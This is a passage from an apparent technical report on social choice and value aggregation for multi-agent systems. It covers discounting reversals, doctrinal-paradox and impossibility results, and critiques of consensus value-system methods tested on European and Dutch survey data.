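Agents who agree about what will happen can still disagree about how much later benefits matter. A discount factor of 0.9 means that a benefit one step away counts for 90% as much as the same benefit now. Suppose Anna's factor is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.9, and a planner averages their discounted values. A benefit $t$ steps away then counts for

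$$D(t) = \frac{0.5^t + 0.9^t}{2}.$$

The planner can give both of them 10 now or 13.5 one step later. The later benefit is worth $13.5 \times 0.7 = 9.45$, so the planner takes the 10. If the same choice lies two steps ahead, the 10 is worth $10 \times 0.53 = 5.3$ and the 13.5 is worth $13.5 \times 0.427 \approx 5.76$, so the planner plans to wait. Two steps later it faces the original choice and takes the 10 instead, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

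The reversal occurs because Anna's weight falls faster with delay than Ben's. Two steps ahead, her weight is 0.25 and his is 0.81, so his more patient preference dominates. When that step arrives, the planner weights them equally again.

Averaging the discount factors themselves avoids reversals. A planner with a single factor of 0.7 always takes the 10. But this planner can reject plans that both agents want. Suppose a plan gives each agent 46 now, takes 140 from each at the next step, and gives each 100 at the step after that. Anna values it at $46 - 70 + 25 = 1$ and Ben at $46 - 126 + 81 = 1$, but the planner values it at $46 - 98 + 49 = -3$.

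Pitis shows that this conflict is general. The agents and the planner must all maximise expected utility and be dynamically consistent, meaning that what they prefer today for tomorrow is what they will prefer tomorrow. The planner must also satisfy Pareto indifference, give every agent some influence and handle any combination of agents. Pitis proves that no planner can meet all these conditions if its preferences, like the agents', depend only on the current state and what follows. The proof uses options between which Anna is indifferent and Ben is not. Only Ben's preference then matters to the planner, so it must discount as he does. With the roles reversed, it must also discount as Anna does, which is impossible if their discount factors differ.

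Pitis illustrates the problem with a single person who values both work and play. A step of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a step of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the table is the same each day, so a person who always follows the best plan plays every day, which is the worst plan.

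The remedy is to make the weights depend on the past by multiplying each agent's or value's weight by its discount factor after each step. Play and work start with weights of 1, which become 0.5 and 0.9 after one step. Playing again before working is now worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 2.7 = 2.68$, and working at once is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$, so the person starts work as planned. In the choice between 10 and 13.5, by then the planner's weights would be in the ratio 0.25 to 0.81, so it would wait.

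A reward that depends only on the current state cannot reproduce this behaviour, even though each agent's own reward depends only on the current state. To track the relevant history, the system needs to store just one extra number per agent or value, which it updates at every step. The update resembles Critch's, but the multiplier is the agent's discount factor rather than the probability that the agent gave to what happened.

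This consistency has a drawback similar to the one Ben's forecasts had for him. After ten steps, Ben's weight is $(0.9/0.5)^{10}$, or about 357, times Anna's. Anna still cares as much as ever about what happens to her then, but the planner follows the preferences she had at the start, when the tenth step seemed far away. Pitis describes this as a dictatorship of the first period. If each time step stands for a generation, the first generation's preferences bind all later generations.

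One of Pitis's compromises resets the weights every $N$ steps. Another, called historical discounting, lets past weights fade gradually. A parameter $\eta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the accumulated weights the system keeps, and the rest comes from people's current preferences. In a test case, a person gradually stops wanting constant play and comes to value play once every ten steps. With $\eta = 0$, the system plays for the first five steps before switching to the new pattern, and the result is worth 2.635 judged by the person's initial preferences. With $\eta = 1$, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 on the same measure but ignores the later change in preferences. With $\eta = 0.9$, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every ten steps. This is worth 3.105, about 3% less than with $\eta = 1$, but it takes the later preferences into account.

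## Whether values or agents are combined first

Rules such as the sum and the Nash product start from one overall score for each agent, so Anna has already weighed security against privacy before anyone compares her with Ben. A group could also settle how good a change is for security, then how good it is for privacy, and only then weigh the two values against each other. The model of Sierra and colleagues allows both routes:

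- **Person by person:** each agent combines its own values, and the group then combines the agents' overall scores.
- **Value by value:** the group combines everyone's scores on each value, and then combines the values.

As with the park cameras, plain averages give the same result either way, because both orders average every number in the table. Weighted averages also give the same result, as long as all agents give the values the same weights and each agent has the same influence on every value.

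### Mixed rules

Suppose a change affects two values, and the group averages over values but judges by the worse-off agent. We let the old state count as 0 for both agents, so that the degrees also serve as grades of the new state. (This example and the later one with weights are this report's own.)

| | First value | Second value | Average over values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
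| Ben | −0.6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Lower of the two | −0.6 | −0.6 | |

If values are combined first, each agent averages 0.2, so the worse-off agent has 0.2 and the group favours the change. If agents are combined first, the lower score on each value is −0.6, so the average is −0.6 and the group opposes the change. The second calculation uses Ben's score on one value and Anna's on the other, so it describes a person who loses on both values, but no such person exists. Under these two rules, combining agents first can never give the higher result, because no agent scores below the group's lowest score on any value.

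Sierra and colleagues note that the two routes also agree under averages other than the arithmetic one. Under the median, they can disagree. Suppose Anna scores a change at 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 on three values, Ben scores it at 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and Clara gives −0.5 throughout. Taking each agent's median first gives 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the group's median is 0.5. Taking the median for each value first gives 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so the group's median is −0.5.

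Mathematicians have studied which rules pass the test. If the same rule $F$ combines two agents and two values, the order is irrelevant when

$$F(F(x,y),F(u,v)) = F(F(x,u),F(y,v)),$$

a condition called bisymmetry. *On noncontinuous bisymmetric strictly monotone operations* (2026) proves that a symmetric, strictly increasing rule with this property must be a quasi-arithmetic mean on any interval whose endpoints it leaves unchanged (so that combining an endpoint with itself gives that endpoint). Such a mean transforms the scores, averages them and transforms the result back. The geometric mean, which does this with logarithms, is one example. Kocsis (2009) considers the more general case in which each stage may use a different rule, where the continuous, strictly monotone solutions again add up transformed scores.

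Taking the minimum at both stages also gives the same result in either order, namely the lowest number in the table, but it ignores all the other numbers. A group that wants every score to count and the order not to matter is therefore largely limited to some form of addition.

### Averaging importance and interpretation separately

So far, both agents have treated the two values as equally important. Suppose instead that Anna puts nearly all her weight on the first value and Ben on the second.

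| | Weights | Degrees | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, −1 | 0.62 |
| Ben | 0.1, 0.9 | −1, 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.1, −0.1 | −0.1 |

Anna's overall score is $0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.62$, and Ben's is the same. If the group averages the weights and the degrees separately and then combines the averages, its score is −0.1. The group then opposes a change that both members favour, which violates unanimity even though every step is an ordinary average.

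The reason is that an average of products is not the product of the averages. For each value $v$,

$$\overline{w_v d_v} = \overline{w_v}\;\overline{d_v} + \mathrm{cov}(w_v, d_v),$$

where $w_v$ is an agent's weight, $d_v$ is its degree, a bar marks an average over agents and cov is the covariance. The covariance is positive when the people who care most about a value also judge the change most favourably by it. Here it is 0.36 for each value, and adding 0.72 to −0.1 restores the 0.62. Distance-based methods, which look for the consensus closest to everyone's views, can lose the same information if they treat importance and interpretation separately.

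We can fix the value-by-value method by giving people more say on the values they care more about. On the first value, Anna's degree then has a weight of 0.9 and Ben's a weight of 0.1, which gives 0.62. The second value also gives 0.62. The combined result always equals the average of the agents' overall scores. But this method lets the people who care most about security decide what counts as secure, and it rewards anyone who exaggerates how much they care.

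Decisions under uncertainty use the same arithmetic, with probabilities in place of weights and utilities in place of degrees, as in Anna and Ben's bet on the weather. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved an early version of the impossibility result for such cases in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*. If a group combines beliefs and utilities separately, and its rule for combining beliefs respects unanimity, it can guarantee Pareto optimality only by adopting one member's beliefs.

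Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler show that averaging beliefs and utilities separately follows from a modified Pareto condition. Separate averaging is therefore a defensible choice for someone who shares Mongin's doubts about spurious unanimity.

### One word with opposed meanings

Combining values first also assumes that people mean the same thing by each value. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, describe two people who both rank security first. One thinks security requires widespread gun ownership, so that people can protect themselves, and the other thinks it requires strict gun control. A consensus will also put security first, but its interpretation of security may match neither person's.

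Suppose a law makes guns easier to buy, and the two people score it at 0.9 and −0.9 on security. The average is 0, so the group's most important value no longer counts for or against the law, and a minor value such as cost can determine the result. Combining each person's values first also produces something close to a tie, but without treating the two people as if they shared a view of security.

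*Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025), another version of the same paper, suggests several remedies. One is to split the value into "personal security" and "public security", so that the disagreement is about how important each one is. Another is to group people with similar interpretations and compute a separate consensus for each group. People could also discuss the meaning of the word before anyone combines their scores.

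Splitting security into two values makes the disagreement visible, but a plain average then counts security twice. Separate consensuses preserve what people mean, but a country can't have two gun laws at once, so someone still has to combine the results. Discussion may bring people closer together, although Abia Alonso and colleagues warn of groupthink and polarisation.

They also propose a principle called Minimal Decision Divergence, which selects the consensus whose decisions differ least from those each person's own value system would produce. This keeps a stated set of group values but tests it against people's overall verdicts. A consensus that rejected the change Anna and Ben both scored at 0.62 would do badly on that test. The proposal is still an outline, and Abia Alonso and colleagues leave developing such a method to future work.

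### The doctrinal paradox

Courts face a similar choice between routes. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a case, taken from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, in which three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
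|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the doctrinal paradox, the judges find the defendant not liable if they vote on liability, but liable if they vote on the two premises and apply the law to the results. Voting on liability resembles the person-by-person route, and voting on the premises resembles the value-by-value route.

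Voting on premises can override a unanimous conclusion. List and Pettit imagine three employees who would give up a pay rise for a safety measure only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different premise, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise. But each premise has a majority of two to one, so a group that reasons from its votes on the premises gives it up.

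List and Pettit prove that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a group of at least two people judges two independent propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its negation. The rule must satisfy three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** it accepts every combination of individually rational judgements.
- **Anonymity:** it doesn't matter who holds which judgement.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the pattern of individual judgements on it, and in the same way for every proposition.

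No such rule always produces group judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts).

The judges' votes are enough to prove this for three people. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q "the defendant broke it". P, Q and the negation of "P and Q" have two supporters each, so by anonymity and systematicity the group must accept all three or reject all three. It can't accept all three, because they can't all be true. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which contradicts its rejection of P.

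The theorem doesn't automatically apply to preference degrees. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compare it with Arrow's theorem and distinguish judgements from preferences. In the court case, liability follows from the premises by law, but an overall preference follows from degrees only when there is a fixed rule for combining them. If everyone uses the same weighted sum and the group averages the numbers, combining values first or agents first gives the same result. The two results can still conflict if people vote yes or no on each value.

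Suppose a town adopts a norm if it promotes at least two of four values. Three residents all think a proposed norm promotes safety, and each thinks it also promotes one other value, different for each resident. All three therefore favour the norm. But if they vote on each value separately, only safety gets a majority, so the town rejects the norm.

Nehring's *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (2005) shows that changing the size of the required majority does not always prevent a group from overriding a unanimous verdict. When a decision requires meeting more than one, but not all, of four or more criteria, every non-dictatorial rule that decides each criterion separately will sometimes override a unanimous verdict. Higher majorities do prevent this when the decision requires meeting every criterion. With three criteria, requiring more than two thirds of the votes on each is enough.

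A group can respect unanimity by not deciding each criterion separately. One of Nehring's examples is a rule that chooses, from the consistent sets of judgements, the one whose least popular judgement has the most support. This rule can change a verdict in a way that would be hard to explain to the defendant. In a seven-judge case, the panel reverses its finding on negligence after two judges change their minds about whether the defendant had a duty of care, even though no judge has changed their view of negligence.

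### Overall verdicts and public reasons

The best argument for combining each person's values first is that people know what a change means to them overall. Anna and Ben each gain on the value they care about most and lose on one they care little about. A group that rejects the change on their behalf relies on average priorities that neither of them holds.

Mongin denies that their agreement settles the matter. In one version of his bridge example, everyone knows for certain that a bridge will end a traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. One group wants the first effect and regrets the second, and the other has the opposite preferences. Both support the bridge because each cares more about the effect it wants. Their unanimity is therefore spurious, even though they agree about the facts.

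A defender of unanimity can reply that giving each group what it cares about most is itself a reason to build. Mongin would answer that a preference is not by itself a reason. He gives much more weight to the principle of favouring a change that improves everyone's *welfare*. The dispute therefore depends partly on what the 0.62 measures. Overriding it is hard to justify if it measures how much better Anna's life will go, but the planner has more room to ask for her reasons if it measures her opinion about what is good for the town.

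Nehring makes a similar distinction between shared self-interest and shared responsibility. Two investors can put money into a project that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One gives the events probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9% and would refuse to invest. If the group averages their estimates for each event, it gets 0.5 for both, which raises the chance of success to 25%, so the group invests.

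Nehring thinks the group should follow its members' shared refusal if the money is their own, since overriding it would be paternalistic. But if they are trustees managing a child's inheritance, their preferences don't count in themselves, and their estimates serve only as information about the two events. Because the events are independent, it shouldn't matter which trustee is optimistic about which event, so the group may reasonably invest. Nehring admits that this is close to a paradox, because either trustee acting alone would be right to refuse.

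This distinction helps with the case of Anna and Ben, where averaging each value separately ignores which scores belong to the same person. That information is arguably irrelevant when trustees judge whether a project will succeed, but when residents' own lives will change, it shows whether each of them gets what matters to them. This is a good reason to design software that chooses a park plan for residents so that it combines each person's scores first. A panel that assesses grant applications against published criteria has better reason to combine its members' scores on each criterion first.

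Many public decisions mix the two roles. Residents who vote on cameras have their own safety at stake, but also some responsibility for visitors and children who do not vote. Unlike a total of private verdicts, the value-by-value route lets an official say that the town finds the plan safer but less private, and people can challenge either finding. The official can also apply the same findings to the next proposal.

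Nehring suggests that such reasons could justify an outcome that only a minority supports, if the group's stated judgements favour it. He sees no point in using them against a unanimous verdict about people's own interests, because there is "no need for legitimation without contestation".

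## Computing a consensus value system from survey data

In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) use survey data to aggregate the value systems of 34 European countries, value by value. The result is a *consensus value system* that represents the whole group, which software could use as if it belonged to one agent.

### Judgements about actions

In this method, an agent's value system consists of two tables. The *preference matrix* compares values in pairs on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference. For example, an agent might prefer environmental protection to economic development with a grade of 0.75. The *judgement matrix* records how strongly each value supports or opposes each action, from −1 to 1. It has separate entries for performing and not performing an action, an idea Lera-Leri and colleagues take from the philosopher Roderick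 Chisholm.

Unlike a preference degree, a judgement rates an action regardless of the state it leads to. This suits some values that an ordering of states handles badly. For example, betraying a partner can score −1 even if everyone's wealth ends up the same. Separate scores for doing and not doing an action can also distinguish duty from generosity. Donating a kidney to a stranger might score 1 and not donating 0, while keeping a promise might score 0.2 and not keeping it −1.

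The drawback is that an action gets the same score in all circumstances. Divorce, for example, has one score whether it ends a violent marriage or a dull one. Judgements about actions also can't capture the effect of a tax on "salary received", because the tax changes the state that the action leads to but not the action itself. To assess the tax, we would have to treat introducing it as a separate action and ask people to judge that.

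### A distance with an adjustable exponent

The consensus is the table that lies closest to everyone's tables. If $r_{ik}$ is agent $i$'s entry in cell $k$, $x_k$ is the consensus entry and $w_i$ is the agent's weight, the distance to minimise is

$$U_p = \Big(\sum_i \sum_k w_i\,|r_{ik} - x_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The exponent $p$ can be any number from 1 upwards. The program minimises this distance separately for the judgements and the preferences between values, so it can produce a consensus against a change everyone favours, as separate averaging did for Anna and Ben.

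For any finite $p$, each cell contributes its own sum, so we can find the best entry one cell at a time. Three exponents give familiar results:

- **$p = 1$ gives the median.** If we raise $x$ slightly, it moves away from everyone below it and towards everyone above it. The total distance therefore falls as long as more weight lies above $x$ than below, and it stops falling at the weighted median.
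- **$p = 2$ gives the mean.** The derivative of $\sum_i w_i (r_i - x)^2$ is $2\sum_i w_i(x - r_i)$, which is zero when $x$ is the weighted mean.
- **$p = \infty$ gives the midpoint between the extremes.** As $p$ grows, the largest disagreement dominates the sum. For a single cell, the largest disagreement is smallest halfway between the lowest and highest entries.

Suppose five people score an action at 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. The median is 0.1, the mean is 0.26 and the midpoint is 0.5. Weights have no effect on the midpoint, because taking the $p$-th root turns each weight into $w_i^{1/p}$, which approaches 1 as $p$ grows.

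Lera-Leri and colleagues call $p = 1$ utilitarian and $p = \infty$ egalitarian, and treat the exponents in between as compromises.

### The European Values Study

Lera-Leri and colleagues use data from the European Values Study, a large survey of attitudes. They consider two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, adoption by same-sex couples and divorce. A country's preference for religiosity is the share of respondents who say religion is important in their lives. Its judgement of an action by religiosity is those respondents' average opinion of the action, and its judgement by permissiveness is everyone else's average opinion. The survey has no questions about not performing an action, so they assume its score is the opposite of the score for performing it. This assumption rules out cases like the kidney donation.

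The study is meant to illustrate the method, not to describe Europe, and its coding limits what the numbers show about European values. Georgia's 0.94 for religiosity is the share of Georgians who find religion important, not the strength of their preference for it. Judgements "by permissiveness" are those of people who don't find religion important, so they may have little to do with permissiveness. In Azerbaijan, the judgement of adoption by permissiveness is −0.85 because these people also oppose adoption.

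Because of the coding, weighting a country's two judgements by its preferences gives back its average opinion of the action. We can therefore check how much the study loses by aggregating preferences and judgements separately. For adoption, the loss is small: the plain average of the 34 national opinions is about −0.128, and combining the separate averages gives −0.135.

| | Preference for religiosity | Adoption, by religiosity | Divorce, by religiosity | Adoption, by permissiveness | Divorce, by permissiveness |
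|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$, equal weights | 0.504 | −0.288 | 0.013 | −0.054 | 0.318 |
| $p = 1$, weighted by population | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.123 | 0.187 | 0.503 |
| $p = \infty$, either weighting | 0.580 | −0.158 | 0.029 | −0.077 | 0.234 |

The 0.58 in the last row is the midpoint between Georgia's 0.94 and Czechia's 0.22. It doesn't depend on the views of the other 32 countries or on any country's population. If every Georgian found religion important, the European consensus would rise to 0.61.

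With equal weights and $p = 1$, the method doesn't determine whether religiosity or permissiveness is preferred, although Lera-Leri and colleagues report a slight preference for religiosity. Religiosity leads in 17 countries and permissiveness in the other 17. The two middle countries are Lithuania, at 0.48, and Russia, at 0.51, and every number between them gives the same minimum distance. The program returned 0.504, but 0.49 would have been equally good and put permissiveness first.

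A similar problem affects the judgements at $p = \infty$. The program minimises the largest disagreement anywhere in the table, and that occurs over adoption judged by permissiveness, where Azerbaijan and Iceland are 1.55 apart. The best possible consensus is still 0.775 from each of them. Any other entry can then take any value that keeps it within 0.775 of every country. From the published country figures, we can work out how much freedom this leaves:

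| Judgement | Lowest country | Highest country | Equally good consensus entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption, by permissiveness | Azerbaijan, −0.85 | Iceland, 0.70 | −0.075 only |
| Adoption, by religiosity | Azerbaijan, −0.83 | Iceland, 0.54 | −0.235 to −0.055 |
| Divorce, by permissiveness | Armenia, −0.45 | Sweden, 0.76 | −0.015 to 0.325 |
| Divorce, by religiosity | Georgia, −0.50 | Sweden, 0.56 | −0.215 to 0.275 |

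The method therefore doesn't determine whether religiosity counts for or against divorce. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) repeats the calculation with the same data and reports 0.159 instead of 0.234 for divorce by permissiveness. The other two undetermined entries also change slightly. Both sets of results are optimal. Taking the midpoint of each cell separately would remove the ambiguity. So would minimising the largest disagreement first, then the next largest, and so on, much as leximin does for people's welfare.

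### Dutch energy policy

The 2024 paper also uses a consultation on energy policy that the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân held in 2020. Residents divided 100 points among six policy options and explained their choices in writing. Earlier researchers had used the points and explanations to estimate which of five values each resident considered relevant to each option, and how each resident ranked the values. Lera-Leri and colleagues aggregate these estimates for 795 residents.

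| | Ranking of the values | Relevance of values to options |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | Cost-effectiveness and nature tie for first; leadership, cooperation and self-determination tie behind them | 0 in every cell |
| $p = 2$ | Cost-effectiveness, then nature, then the other three tied | The share of residents who made each connection |
| $p = \infty$ | All five tie | 0.5 in every cell |

Each resident's relevance entries are 0 or 1, so the median is 1 only if at least half of the residents make the same connection. The most common connection, between leadership and the option in which the municipality takes charge, was made by 45.2% of residents. The consensus at $p = 1$ is therefore that no value is relevant to any option. At $p = \infty$, every value is half relevant to every option, because in each cell at least one resident entered 0 and at least one entered 1. Both tables give all six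 options the same score, so neither can help the municipality choose a policy. The residents' points were more informative, averaging 29 for the municipality taking charge and 5 for becoming a major energy supplier.

The ranking of values may also partly reflect how the researchers estimated it. They scored each value by the points a resident gave to the options it was relevant to. They initially assumed that cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six options and leadership to only three. A value relevant to every option gets all 100 points however a resident distributes them. The researchers then corrected these assumptions using each resident's explanations, but if we apply the same scoring rule to the average points and average relevance at $p = 2$, leadership comes first with about 15 points and cost-effectiveness gets about 11. This is only a rough check, because it uses averages instead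 of individual residents' answers.

### Whether the ethical labels fit

Utilitarianism is about how well people's lives go, and so is John Rawls's concern for the worst-off members of society, which Lera-Leri and colleagues cite in support of $p = \infty$. The distance $U_p$ instead measures how far a consensus lies from people's stated opinions. In the European data, the "worst-off" countries are Azerbaijan and Iceland, because their opinions on adoption are the most extreme. The calculation gives no extra weight to same-sex couples who want to adopt or to children who need parents, although the decision affects them most.

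Even if we treat distance from the consensus as a harm, $p = \infty$ doesn't protect the person who is harmed most overall. Suppose Anna differs from the consensus by 0.5 on each of ten judgements, and Ben differs by 0.6 on one judgement and agrees with the rest. The rule prioritizes reducing Ben's 0.6, although Anna's disagreements add up to 5.

Calling $p = 1$ utilitarian assumes that harm grows in proportion to distance. If harm grows with the square of the distance, the mean minimises total harm, and the utilitarian exponent is 2. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) use squared distances and maximise the sum of the resulting utilities, as utilitarians usually recommend, but they write that their solutions "could be considered an egalitarian solution". The names median, mean and midpoint describe the calculations better, without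 implying that moral philosophy has settled which one to use.

Labels aside, the choice of $p$ still involves a trade-off between the largest disagreement and the average one. In the Dutch rankings, moving from $p = 1$ to $p = \infty$ reduces the largest disagreement from three places to two and raises the average disagreement by 8%. For the relevance of values to options, the same move halves the largest disagreement but makes the average one about seven times as large, which is a poor trade because the resulting table is uninformative.

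### Several agreements instead of one

When people disagree as sharply as the two who interpreted security in opposite ways, a single consensus may represent neither side. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues therefore let agents form groups, each with its own consensus. An agent has a matrix that rates each option by each value, a set of weights for the values that add up to 1, and a tolerance for disagreement about each. The method is decentralised, meaning that agents exchange views with their neighbours in a network and no central program collects everyone's data. It works as follows:

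1. Link every two agents whose matrices and weights both differ by less than the smaller of their tolerances.
2. Move each agent's matrix and weights slightly towards those of its neighbours, and slightly back towards its own original views. The pull back is stronger for values the agent considers important.
3. If an entry has left the allowed range, return it to the nearest allowed value.
4. Compare the agents' current views, remove links between those now too far apart, and add links between those now close enough.
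5. Repeat, making the pull towards the original views weaker over time, until the agents in each connected group agree.

The tolerances are meant to limit how far an agreement can be from each member's original views, but step 4 compares only the agents' current views with each other. Suppose five agents score an action at −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, all with a tolerance of 0.5 and the same weights. Each is linked to the next, so with small steps all five converge on 0. The first and last agents have then moved by 0.8, which exceeds their tolerance. To enforce the limit, the program would also have to compare each agent's current views with its original ones.

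The agreement is not a plain average either. The method gives an agent with original score $r_i$ and weight $\omega_i$ on a value a utility of $-\big((x - r_i)/(1-\omega_i)\big)^2$ for the group score $x$. Setting the derivative of the group's total to zero gives

$$x = \frac{\sum_i r_i/(1-\omega_i)^2}{\sum_i 1/(1-\omega_i)^2}.$$

In the paper's example, four friends rate the safety of travelling by private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1 out of 7, and give safety weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The plain average is 3.5, but the formula gives about 3.06 because it counts the second friend's rating four times as much as the first's. People who care more about a value have more influence on the group's ratings for that value, as in the repair that made the value-by-value route respect Anna's and Ben's overall verdicts.

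This effect can become extreme. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also apply their method to the European data, where Georgia's weight of 0.94 on religiosity gives it an influence of $1/0.06^2 \approx 278$, compared with 4 for Russia. With a moderate tolerance, the countries split into a mostly Western group and a mostly Eastern group that includes Italy and Portugal. The description of the Eastern group fits the 17 countries where most people find religion important. If we apply the formula to those 17, Georgia has 49% of the total influence over the consensus judgement of adoption with respect to religiosity. The result is −0.61, close to the published −0.62, while the plain average is −0.51.

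The paper also states that the more religious group rates both adoption and divorce higher than the more permissive group does. The country data show the opposite, so the labels on the two groups' matrices are probably swapped.

The number of groups depends on the tolerance, which Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues set from the distances between pairs of agents. They use estimates for 876 participants in the Dutch consultation.

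| Tolerance | Groups of Dutch participants | Groups of European countries |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile of the distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | 1 |

With the strictest tolerance, most of the Dutch participants are in one large group, and many of the other groups have a single member. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the solution with eight groups. They rank the six energy policies for each group with a standard method that compares each policy with an ideal one. One group ranks becoming a major energy supplier first, and another ranks it last. A single consensus would have hidden this conflict, but the rankings don't show how many people are on each side.

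Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that individual utilities improve substantially over the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues. They measure the improvement with the utility function that their own method maximises. They compare against the consensus for $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$, but not for $p = 2$, the only one of the three that minimises squared distance, though it gives extra influence to people who care more. Having more groups also tends to raise the score, however well or badly people are grouped. If everyone formed a group of one, every utility would be zero, the highest possible. A more convincing test would compare methods that produce the same number of groups and check how well each group's consensus predicts held-out choices.

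### Learning the groups from choices

The methods so far require a numerical value system for each agent as input. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead learn value systems and groups together from people's comparisons between pairs of options. In their 2025 paper, they represent a society's value system as one shared interpretation of each value, several sets of weights, and an assignment of each person to one of those sets.

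They judge a solution by two measures. *Representativeness* is the average share of a person's stated preferences that the weights assigned to that person reproduce. If the weights reproduce 90% of Anna's comparisons and 70% of Ben's, representativeness is 0.8. *Conciseness* is how often the two most similar sets of weights disagree about the comparisons. A conciseness of 0 means that at least two groups have weights that always lead to the same preferences, so one of them is redundant. Giving each person separate weights can make representativeness high but tends to lower conciseness. The utilities that Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report do not include this penalty for redundant groups.

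The two approaches also treat disagreements about meaning differently. In the decentralised method, each group has its own interpretation of every value, so supporters and opponents of gun control can form separate groups that both put security first. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' shared interpretation would misrepresent at least one side, but it makes the weights of different groups comparable. If one group gives efficiency a weight of 0.6 and another gives it 0.3, both weights are on the same scale.

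The 2025 paper tests the method on real choices between train journeys and checks whether the groups match people's reasons for travelling, such as shopping or business. Someone who travels for work on Monday and goes shopping on Saturday may belong in a different group each day, so the weights may describe situations as much as people. In 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the approach to sequences of decisions. For each group, the software learns a policy that is approximately Pareto optimal with respect to the values. As it learns, people compare whole paths, both overall and by each value.

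### A consensus about the exponent

People could agree on the rule that combines their views instead of forming groups. Trevorrow and Ajmeri, in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, object that earlier methods let the system's designer choose the exponent $p$. Their method, HCVA, selects $p$ based on how strongly each agent says it prefers utilitarianism to egalitarianism.

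But combining those answers already requires an exponent. HCVA avoids choosing one in advance by aggregating the answers repeatedly, starting at $p = 1$ and raising $p$ by 0.1 until the result barely changes. It then averages all the results and selects the exponent whose result is closest to that average.

This procedure has a serious flaw, at least as the paper describes it, because the selected exponent doesn't depend on which principle people prefer. Suppose every agent swapped its scores for utilitarianism and egalitarianism. The two scores would also swap in every aggregate and in the average of the aggregates, so HCVA would select the same exponent. If everyone favoured egalitarianism to the same degree, all the aggregates would be identical, and the search would stop immediately with an exponent near 1, the utilitarian end of the scale.

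Trevorrow and Ajmeri test HCVA on 23 countries in the 2016 European Social Survey. The values are traditionalism and hedonism, and the action is an EU-wide social benefit scheme. They count respondents who agree that differences in living standards should be small as supporting egalitarianism, and those who disagree as supporting utilitarianism. This measure is doubtful because a utilitarian may also want small differences if money does more good for the poor than for the rich. A person's view about incomes is also weak evidence of how they think opinions on tradition should be combined.

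HCVA selects $p = 2.5$. Each country then votes for the method whose consensus is closest to its own value system.

| Method | Votes | Consensus preference for traditionalism | Support for the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCVA, $p = 2.5$ | 10 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Transition point, $p = 2.2$ | 7 | 0.35 | −0.02 |
| $p = 1$ | 4 | 0.35 | −0.02 |
| $p = 10$, standing in for infinity | 1 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Several exponents at once | 1 | 0.37 | −0.01 |

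The transition point is the exponent whose consensus is equally far from the results for $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$. Computing it doesn't use agents' views about ethical principles. HCVA wins the vote, but the five consensuses the countries choose between are nearly identical. Trevorrow and Ajmeri also tried eight artificial sets of views about principles, and the transition point beat HCVA in seven. There is little evidence so far that asking people about principles produces a more representative consensus.

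### When the groups must share one policy

Separate agreements are most useful when each group can have what it wants. A route planner can give different routes to drivers who value efficiency and drivers who value sustainability. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas. This works only if people who agree live near each other. A regional power grid, like a gun law, has to be the same for all the groups.

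The program then has to aggregate the groups' agreements. As future work, Lera-Leri and colleagues propose finding a consensus within each community and then one among the communities. If both rounds use plain averages and each group counts in proportion to its size, the result is the same as the average over all individuals. If each group counts equally, the result depends on how finely the program divides people. Suppose 90 residents form one group and score a plan at 0.2, while ten others score it at −0.5 but differ too much on other matters to join any group, so each counts as a group of one. The average over residents is 0.13, in favour of the plan, but the average over the eleven groups is −0.44, against it, because each person outside the large group has as much influence as all 90 people in it.

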